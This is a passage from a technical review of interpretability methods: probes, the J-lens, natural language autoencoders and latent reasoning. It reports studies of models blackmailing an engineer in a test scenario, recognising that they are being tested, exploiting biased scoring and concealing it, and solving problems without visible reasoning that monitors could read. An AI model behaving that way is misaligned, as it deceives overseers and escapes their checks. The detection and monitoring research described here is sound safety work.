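In a study also from November 2026, Sion tested whether a model choosing between two paths represents the one it doesn't choose before it makes the choice. The model, Gemma-4-31B, received a list of rules describing a small network of states. Action A led down one branch and action B down another, with rewards at the ends, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Sion recorded the model's activations immediately before the answer and tried to recover from them the state two steps along the branch the model did not choose.

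Sion discarded an earlier target, the final state of the unchosen branch, because in all 300 pilot problems it was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so anyone could find it without tracing a path. Sion also checked that the model, Gemma, could do the task. Gemma answered 48 of 60 problems correctly at the length used for the main experiment. Three other models failed a screening test.

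Sion tested a probe that had to pick the correct one of six candidate states in both of two related problems, so independent guessing would succeed 1 time in 36 (0.028). Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance, then evaluated the probe once on 293 sealed pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice of A or B, but no activations, scored 0.195. Comparing the probe only with guessing would not have shown how much of the answer could be predicted from the text.

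Later diagnostics pointed to a defect in the probe. It compared the model's activation with a fixed vector for each candidate's name, taken out of context. With those vectors, it could not reliably identify even states that the prompt stated outright. Other linear probes on the same model recovered the model's choice with about 0.97 to 1.00 accuracy. Sion then replaced the fixed vectors with the activations the model computes when it reads each name in the prompt, and the score for pairs rose to about 0.69.

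The probe could have succeeded even if the model had computed nothing about the path it did not choose. Only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each branch. If the model's chosen path runs through one of them, K, a probe that detects K can name the other, R, by elimination. A control that predicted the chosen state and then picked the other scored 0.818, against 0.688 for the probe. Neither more data nor a different probe would have fixed this flaw in the task, because information about the chosen path fully determined the right answer.

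In the repaired design, the unchosen branch splits into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. A paired problem swaps their roles but keeps the chosen path and the candidates the same. The rules that differ come after the candidates' names, so the activations for those names are bit-for-bit identical in both problems. A decoder given only those activations and the model's choice must therefore give the same answer to both problems. Because the correct answer changes, the decoder is right exactly half the time. Any accuracy above 0.5 must come from the activation just before the answer.

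The repaired probe scored 0.521 (p = 0.18), which is compatible with guessing. It scored 0.703 when the swapped rules instead came before the candidates' names. In that order, the names' activations could already reflect the swap, and Sion attributes the result to a combination of those activations and the activation before the answer. The higher score does not show that the model had worked through the unchosen path.

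Sion also corrected the chance level. The original plan counted a pair as a success if both answers were right and assumed that guessing would succeed 25% of the time. But a decoder that has no information and always switches its answer between the two problems is either right twice or wrong twice, so it succeeds in half the pairs. In simulations, such a decoder passed the original test every time. *Persona Perspectives* accounts for a similar dependence. Statements on the same topic are likely to vary together, so it swaps the persona labels for all of them at once.

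From these experiences Sion drew up an evidence matrix, which pairs each claim about a represented alternative with the experiment it needs.

| Contrast | What researchers do | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Change the unchosen path and keep the choice, and as much else as possible, the same | The signal follows the alternative |
| Reconstruction resistance | Compare the probe with decoders that see only the prompt, the chosen action or the candidates | These simpler decoders do not explain the signal |
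| Prospective computation | Vary how much searching the task requires and look for structured changes in the activations | The activations are compatible with a particular way of computing the alternative |
| Causal intervention | Disturb the suspected representation and measure the predicted effect | The representation contributes to the choice, provided the edit is selective |

Sion's own experiments address only alternative specificity and reconstruction resistance, and Sion calls the matrix provisional. The matrix's most useful requirement is that researchers write down before the experiment which inputs stay constant, which rival explanation this excludes and the strongest permissible claim. That would be good practice for a probe of any property.

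### What a failed probe shows

*Case Study* argues that a probe is more informative when it fails, because success might reflect either a real representation or an accident of geometry, whereas low accuracy would count against the claim that the model represents the property. Sion is more cautious and holds that a failure shows only the limits of what one instrument can detect in one set of cases.

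The evidence favours Sion. In the first version of the repaired experiment, the probe had to pass a positive control by identifying the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates. It scored 0.399, well below the required 0.80, so Sion classified its failure on the unchosen path as inconclusive. With more training data and a better choice of layer, the control score rose to 0.886, which showed that the information about the chosen path had been present even when the probe failed the control.

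*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an established truth probe scored 0.628, not far above chance, on personas that assert falsehoods. Reading the activation at the token that ends the turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised the score to 0.900. Adding chat formatting and a new kind of training question raised it to 0.981. Anyone who had stopped at 0.628 might have reported that the models do not separate truth from falsehood when they play a role.

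A failed probe therefore shows that this kind of probe, with this much training data, did not recover the property at this site. The failure is more informative if the same probe passes positive controls of similar difficulty and the sample is large enough to reveal a modest effect. Sion's final result has the positive controls (the repaired probe also recovered the continuation of the *chosen* path, at 0.756) but remains exploratory. Sion estimated that a confirmatory test with 600 groups of problems would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage as small as the observed one, and did not run the test.

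### The case for probes

Probes can be trained with little data or money. Dong and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.909 on unseen kinds of attack with 256 training examples, and Sion's cloud computing for the whole series of experiments cost about $4.24. A probe also yields a number that others can check against controls on new data, which is harder to do with a written description of what an activation seems to mean.

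A monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies the danger, even if the model itself does not use that signal. Dong and colleagues tested their probes on attacks that an automated search had refined until they succeeded. The probes still detected the attacks almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on the two models tested, although the agents had done what the attackers wanted. The researchers call this a knowledge–action gap. They then built a defence that inserts a short warning into the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score is high. On difficult tests, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

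*SynthDeception* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes probes that can detect deception and sabotage better than monitors built on leading models when those monitors see only an agent's actions. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. The second title claims that models "know" they are doing this, which a detector's success can't establish.

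A monitor works only if the association holds in the situations where it matters, and a probe's test score may not show whether it will. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) evaluated lie detectors, including two kinds of probe, on 31 models. When prompts induced the models to lie, detection was better on more capable models. They also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' chains of thought. Both kinds of probe did much worse on these models. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

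## Turning hidden states into words

A probe detects only the property that its designers labelled. A probe trained to detect lies, for example, will not reveal that a model represents an English-speaking user as Russian. Researchers who do not know what to look for can use tools that turn an activation into words. A lens scores every token in the model's vocabulary against the activation and lists the highest-scoring ones, while a verbalizer writes whole sentences.

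### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the end. A model ordinarily rescales its last activation, multiplies it by a fixed table of weights called the unembedding matrix (W_U) and applies the softmax. The logit lens does the same with the activation h(ℓ) after an earlier layer ℓ:

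logit lens = softmax(W_U · norm(h(ℓ)))

All layers add to the same running sum, so the dimensions always fit. But the calculation relies on a concept having the same direction in every layer. That is roughly true near the end of the network and less true in earlier layers, where the resulting words often make no sense.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's July announcement about words on a model's mind. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first translates the activation into the coordinates of the final layer. The translation uses a Jacobian, which is a table of sensitivities. If raising one number in the activation by 0.01 raises some number in the final layer by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. For each layer, the researchers calculated

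J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over a thousand prompts, every token position t and every position t′ from t onwards. The lens is then

J-lens = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

An invented model has two numbers per activation. Its final layer stores the score for "Texas" first and the score for "Austin" second, and a middle layer stores them in reverse order. If the middle activation is (1, 3), the logit lens applies the final layer's order and wrongly ranks "Austin" higher. The Jacobian for this layer swaps the numbers to give (3, 1), so the J-lens correctly ranks "Texas" higher.

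A Jacobian computed on a single prompt also reflects how the model is using a concept in that particular prompt. Averaging over many prompts removes this effect and leaves the words that an activation generally makes the model inclined to say, now or later, if the context calls for them.

An older method, the tuned lens, also learns a translation for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Neel Nanda (2026), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. A translation trained on outputs picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept. If the model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the tuned lens might turn an activation for France into "Paris". The Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal increase in the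 concept, which is too small to set off the further steps that lead from France to Paris. Consistent with this explanation, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and give the answer.

The J-lens is built from the average causal effects of tiny changes made on other prompts. So if "Texas" tops the list for one activation in the Dallas run, that is still only an observation about that run.

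In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers and the next token in the last few. Between them, at about 38% to 92% of the network's depth, it often lists words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Typically about 25 J-lens directions are active at once in this band, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers call this part of the activations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience, but take no position on whether models have experiences. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two proponents of the theory, see several close similarities.

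### Report, control and reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5's reports of its internal states by asking it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer", and the model gave that answer. When they swapped the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations, the model said "Rugby".

The exchange uses the J-lens directions for the two words, set side by side in a matrix V. The researchers calculate the two coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, swap them and write the difference back:

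h(new) = h + V(c(swapped) − c)

The swap turns an activation with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" into one with 1 unit of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby", and leaves everything outside these two directions unchanged. Unlike most substitution tests, it needs no donor run. Across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, the swap moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

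In a test of the model's control over its hidden states, it had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" appeared in the lens across a range of layers. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the lens, followed by "seven" in later layers. None of this showed in the copied sentence. The model's control is imperfect, because a concept also appeared in the lens more often when the model was told to ignore it than when the prompt didn't mention it.

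The tests of reasoning used prompts with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The lens listed "spider", and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, when the intermediate concept was swapped for a random one of the same kind, the answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

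Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" already contains a small component for "8", and the direction for "ant" one for "6", so that swapping the intermediates changes the answer directly. If that were so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

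The researchers also tested whether any direction for a concept would have worked as well. Without using the lens, they averaged activations from prompts about each concept to get a direction. They then split each direction into a J-space part, which can be built from a few J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the naming task and roughly 10–15% in the two-step questions.

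| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

So most of what an ordinary probe could use to recognise a concept may contribute little to the answer. This may partly explain why accurate probes such as Ghosh's can find directions that hardly affect the answer, although nobody has tested this explanation on truth probes.

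A swap worked less well when the same edit had to change the answers to several different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" successfully changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Over sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps between countries were the most reliable. Most failures occurred when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens, as number words did.

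### Present but unused, used but absent

One of the paper's experiments shows most clearly why a word in the lens needs a follow-up test. The model read short passages in languages such as Spanish and did one of several tasks. For Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. The researchers then swapped it for "French". The model now said "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, and the swap disrupts only one.

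Another experiment produced the opposite mismatch. Models can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break each line at about the right place, which requires some estimate of the line's length. During this task the lens listed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

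The lens alone is not enough for safety monitoring, because a model can use a quantity that never appears in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

Broader tests fit these two cases. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero at the heaviest setting. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely fell. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

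The J-lens outputs only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three, and some lists can't be interpreted at all. *R-Lens Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* introduces a variant that changes the backward pass used to compute the Jacobian. This variant detects some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses entirely.

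### Qwen and GPT-2

Attempts to reproduce the work have had different results. Nanda replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and thinks it is well established that some shared working memory for intermediate results exists. He is less sure of the more detailed claims about its properties. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the objection about hidden answers could still hold in those cases. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but also to miss things and produce many false positives.

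*J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* compares the J-lens with the logit lens on two much older and smaller models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The main measure was how high each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict, over 60 prompts. The J-lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the J-lens did better by one place, with the two ranks at 220 and 221. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked the predicted token in the thousands, while the logit lens kept it within the top 43. The implementation seems sound, since setting the Jacobian to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly.

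But predicting the next token is a poor test of a tool for finding intermediate steps. On the spider prompt, "spider" is a good reading of a middle layer, but a lens that ranked it first and the next token, "8", three-thousandth would score very badly. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens is almost useless for predicting the next token until the last few layers.

The second GPT-2 measure is harder to dismiss because it scored the lenses on the next five tokens, and the J-lens is supposed to register what a model may say later. The J-lens did worse at every distance. On GPT-2 medium the gap was 5.0 to 7.3 nats, so it typically gave the right token a probability hundreds of times lower. A lack of data does not seem to explain this, since the author refitted the lens on 150 sequences with little change, and Nanda says that ten short prompts seem to be enough.

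The two replications therefore do not contradict each other, because they tested different claims on different models. Qwen 3.6 27B has about 76 times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have a J-space at all. Swapping intermediates in two-step questions that a small model can answer would be a fairer test. For now, the GPT-2 result is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens beats the logit lens on every model.

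The GPT-2 post also shows that a lens can score well by outputting common tokens, whatever the activation contains. When its author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian, the J-lens began to win at 7 of 11 layers. But its top choices over all 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all generic filler.

### Asking questions about an activation

Verbalizers can express relations that a list of words cannot. Ghandeharioun and colleagues published an early method, Patchscopes, in 2024. Researchers run a model on a text and save the activation at its last token. They then give the model a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", replace the activation at one position with the saved one and let the model complete the sentence. The method needs no training if the same model processes both the text and the prompt.

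Other researchers train the verbalizer. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes it to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers are known from the original text. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that these models do better if they first learn to reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation.

A question directs the oracle to the property of interest, but it also provides a cue for a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but made-up explanation involving memorable brand names.

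The verbalizer's correct answers might also reveal nothing new about the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They compared verbalizers with the same model reading only the original text, using six kinds of question from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only baseline both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

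They then trained another model to recover the input text from the activations, and gave only this imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The average score was again 0.64, although Llama did worse than LIT on the two kinds of question about athletes. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by reconstructing the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked, it tended to fill in its own answers.

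These results show that the tests could not have detected privileged information in the activations, because anyone with the prompt and the same general knowledge could pass them. The activations may still contain such information. A text-only baseline is as necessary here as it was for Sion's probe.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed verbalizers that need no questions or labelled answers, and Anthropic has used them in safety audits. Each verbalizer is part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models adapted from the target model. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description. The activation reconstructor (AR) estimates the original activation from the description alone. The more accurate the estimate, the more information about the activation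 the description must contain.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the description that the AV writes for h

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

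FVE = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.80 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70.

Untrained copies of the target model wrote nonsense when given an activation, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The AV learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the AR learns to reconstruct the activations from the summaries. The warm start brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

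Training then continues with reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the AV writes several descriptions of each activation, the AR reconstructs the activation from each one, and the AV becomes more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the smallest error. At the same time, the AR learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty for drifting too far from the original style helps keep the text readable.

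The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8, but the variance they leave unexplained could still be important. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in Sonnet 4.5's activations, yet it produced most of the effect in the swap experiments. A description could in principle completely miss a component of that size and still score 0.8.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for one on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips, and the AV writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. The J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer once the matrix has been computed.

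### From rabbit to mouse

An NLA can turn text back into activations, so researchers can edit the description and see how the edit affects the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model later ended the couplet with that word.

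The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The AR converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and they scaled the difference and added it to the model's real activation at the line break. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

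Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The description may therefore be right about the rhyme, while the site may not be the best place to change it. The successes could also have occurred simply because adding a "mouse" direction makes the word "mouse" more likely.

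That explanation does not apply to another experiment, in which the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's descriptions and added the resulting difference in activations at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit, although the new text did not include an answer. But the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle, and the experiment does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

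The researchers take the result as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, propose a weaker reading. The added difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if the prompt said even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the state affects the choice but could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. The weaker reading seems safer because the experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

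### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The same question of interpretation arises for evaluation awareness, where the answer matters more. In one safety test, an AI assistant learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

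To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. An automated grader judged the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 of them. In ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it was in a test.

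As expected, steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the rate on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged each time, though several of the differences were within noise.

The researchers say the percentages themselves mean little. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm on one description in a thousand would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

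Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they deny that anyone has shown it to be a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond to all the same manipulations.

In an experiment with the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from Sonnet 4.5's activations in a similar blackmail scenario. The share of responses that explicitly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Whatever exactly these directions represent, removing them changed what the model did. The experiment also measured the size of that change, which cheema found missing from Anthropic's later audit. The model still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of cases, so its good behaviour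 did not depend only on recognising the test.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's main argument is that the training objective does not test whether a description is true. A good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Two models trained together could therefore converge on a text that identifies an activation but misdescribes what it does, much as a library's shelf mark locates a book without describing its plot.

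*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an experiment that comes close to demonstrating this. The researchers trained two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different warm start. The first used Claude's plausible guesses, for instance that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs. The second used deliberately bad guesses, for instance that a baking recipe is about dogs. After reinforcement learning, the second NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as the first, although only 0.7% of its statements were plausible, up from 0.08% before. In the first NLA, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%.

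The model was fairly small, and larger NLAs may behave better. But the result is strong evidence that good reconstruction does not by itself make descriptions accurate, and that much of what makes them seem sensible comes from the warm start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires a description to relate to the activation's meaning. They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes in the wording or word order. These tests would probably not expose an NLA that used "dogs" to mean baking, since the French translation would still mention dogs.

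The NLA's descriptions also contain confabulations. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the text did not contain. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. These findings all concern claims about the input text, which readers can check against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's beliefs that way.

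The researchers respond to such doubts by confirming important findings with other methods. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. These descriptions led the team to training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without comment. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it had worked out in advance, and a separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is worded less carefully and says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who read such claims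 will treat an NLA's text as testimony, or treat a lack of incriminating text as proof of innocence.

The best evidence that NLAs add something beyond the visible text comes from a test on a version of Haiku 3.5. Researchers had used documents about an invented Oxford study to train the model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents that could talk to the model and use an NLA were able to discover the cause of its behavior without access to its training data. In a typical success, the model added chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions linked this to known biases in the scoring.

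Neither the recipe nor the conversation contained that information, but the NLA could have got it from somewhere other than the activations. Its two parts began as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights held traces of the invented study, and Li and colleagues have shown that verbalizers draw on knowledge in their weights. Running the same NLA on activations from a version of Haiku without the secret would help settle this. If its output still mentioned biased scoring, that information would be coming from the verbalizer.

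## Reasoning carried out in hidden states without words

When a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong sum, the evidence suggested that the model had already worked out 491 without writing the calculation down. Researchers call this latent reasoning, but they also use the term for reasoning in models trained to take hidden states as inputs in place of written steps. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy by safety researchers who had noticed that they were misunderstanding each other, names the two separately. "Hidden parallelized reasoning" takes place in activations without appearing in the model's chain of thought. "Neuralese" requires recurrence, in which a model's output vectors become its next inputs, so the reasoning can be arbitrarily long.

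### Unwritten steps in an ordinary model

Going from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single pass is a simple case of the first kind. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) recount in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that Yang and colleagues built a dataset of such two-step questions and recovered the intermediate item from hidden states. The second step can use only the layers that come after the first. If a 26-layer model identifies Texas at layer 20, it has six layers left to find the capital. Biran and colleagues then tried back-patching, which gives the model more layers for the second step by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there.

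Current models can carry out many more than two reasoning steps without writing them down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Success without written steps shows that the activations carried out the necessary computation, but not which steps it involved.

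### Continuous thoughts

Once an ordinary model has converted its last hidden state into a token, the next input holds only the chosen word, even if the hidden state favoured another word almost as much. Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao and colleagues developed at Meta in 2024, skips the conversion:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens latent mode.
2. It takes the last layer's hidden state at that position and uses it directly as the next input vector.
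3. A full pass through the layers produces another hidden state, which becomes the input after that. This repeats a fixed number of times.
4. A second marker closes latent mode, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

With six rounds, the sequence of inputs is

question, opening marker, h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆, closing marker, answer

where each h is a hidden state that the model has fed back to itself, called a continuous thought.

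Training starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps, then replaces those steps with continuous thoughts in stages. For example, if someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, the written solution for the total time is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. In the first latent stage, continuous thoughts replace "10 × 3 = 30" and the model learns to write the rest. By the third stage, the model writes only the answer. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the first thought has to help the model predict that text but doesn't have to encode 30.

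CODI, a 2025 successor, drops the stages. One set of weights learns to solve each problem both with written steps and with a few continuous thoughts. Training pulls the continuous version's hidden state at a position near the answer towards the corresponding hidden state in the written version. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) describes a newer family of methods that feed back a weighted mixture of ordinary token vectors instead of a raw hidden state.

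Hao and colleagues argued that a continuous thought can represent several options at once. They tested this on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must use statements like "every A is a B" to find which of two categories something belongs to. Early thoughts gave weight to several possible next categories, and later ones narrowed the choice. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all the branches of a tree one level at a time.

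Coconut was also accurate on these puzzles. In a replication with GPT-2 small, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports accuracy of 98.0% for Coconut, 74.2% for a model that wrote out its steps and 76.0% for one that answered immediately. On school arithmetic, Coconut scored 33.1%, compared with 41.6% for written steps and 16.8% for immediate answers.

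These comparisons put the model that answered immediately at a disadvantage, because it had not trained on worked solutions and Coconut had. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models that could answer in all three ways. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's advantage over immediate answers disappeared, and CODI's scores were within 0.4 percentage points of those for immediate answers. On arithmetic, latent reasoning ranged from 5.9 points better than answering immediately to 2.4 points worse. So most of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning came from the training data. Adding latent steps did not help Coconut much either. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that its arithmetic accuracy was 32.65% with both six and 21 steps.

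### Decoding the steps in order

A continuous thought is a last-layer hidden state, so researchers can read it with the logit lens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten highest-ranked tokens for each thought and searched them for a complete worked solution in which every number came before the result that depended on it. In their crossword problem, the top-ranked token was 30 at one thought, 40 at a later one and 70 later still.

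They found a valid solution in 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, counting numbers in the question as available. As a control, they searched for solutions from five other problems and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases. They also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. For Coconut on GPT-2, they did so for 67% of its correct answers, even when every step had to match after three such changes.

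That is good evidence that the thoughts contain the problem's intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models use these results, and their figures for wrong answers are a reason for caution. When the models answered incorrectly, a correct solution was also decodable in 24% to 36% of cases, although an incorrect one was encoded more strongly.

The order of the steps is also suggestive. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that in ProsQA, categories further from the starting point tended to gain support at later latent steps, with a rank correlation of 0.833. But the leading candidate often kept changing after the right answer had reached the top. The rates of correction and reversal were almost equal, at 16.1% and 15.6%, so the last steps probably contributed little.

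### Swapping, replacing and removing thoughts

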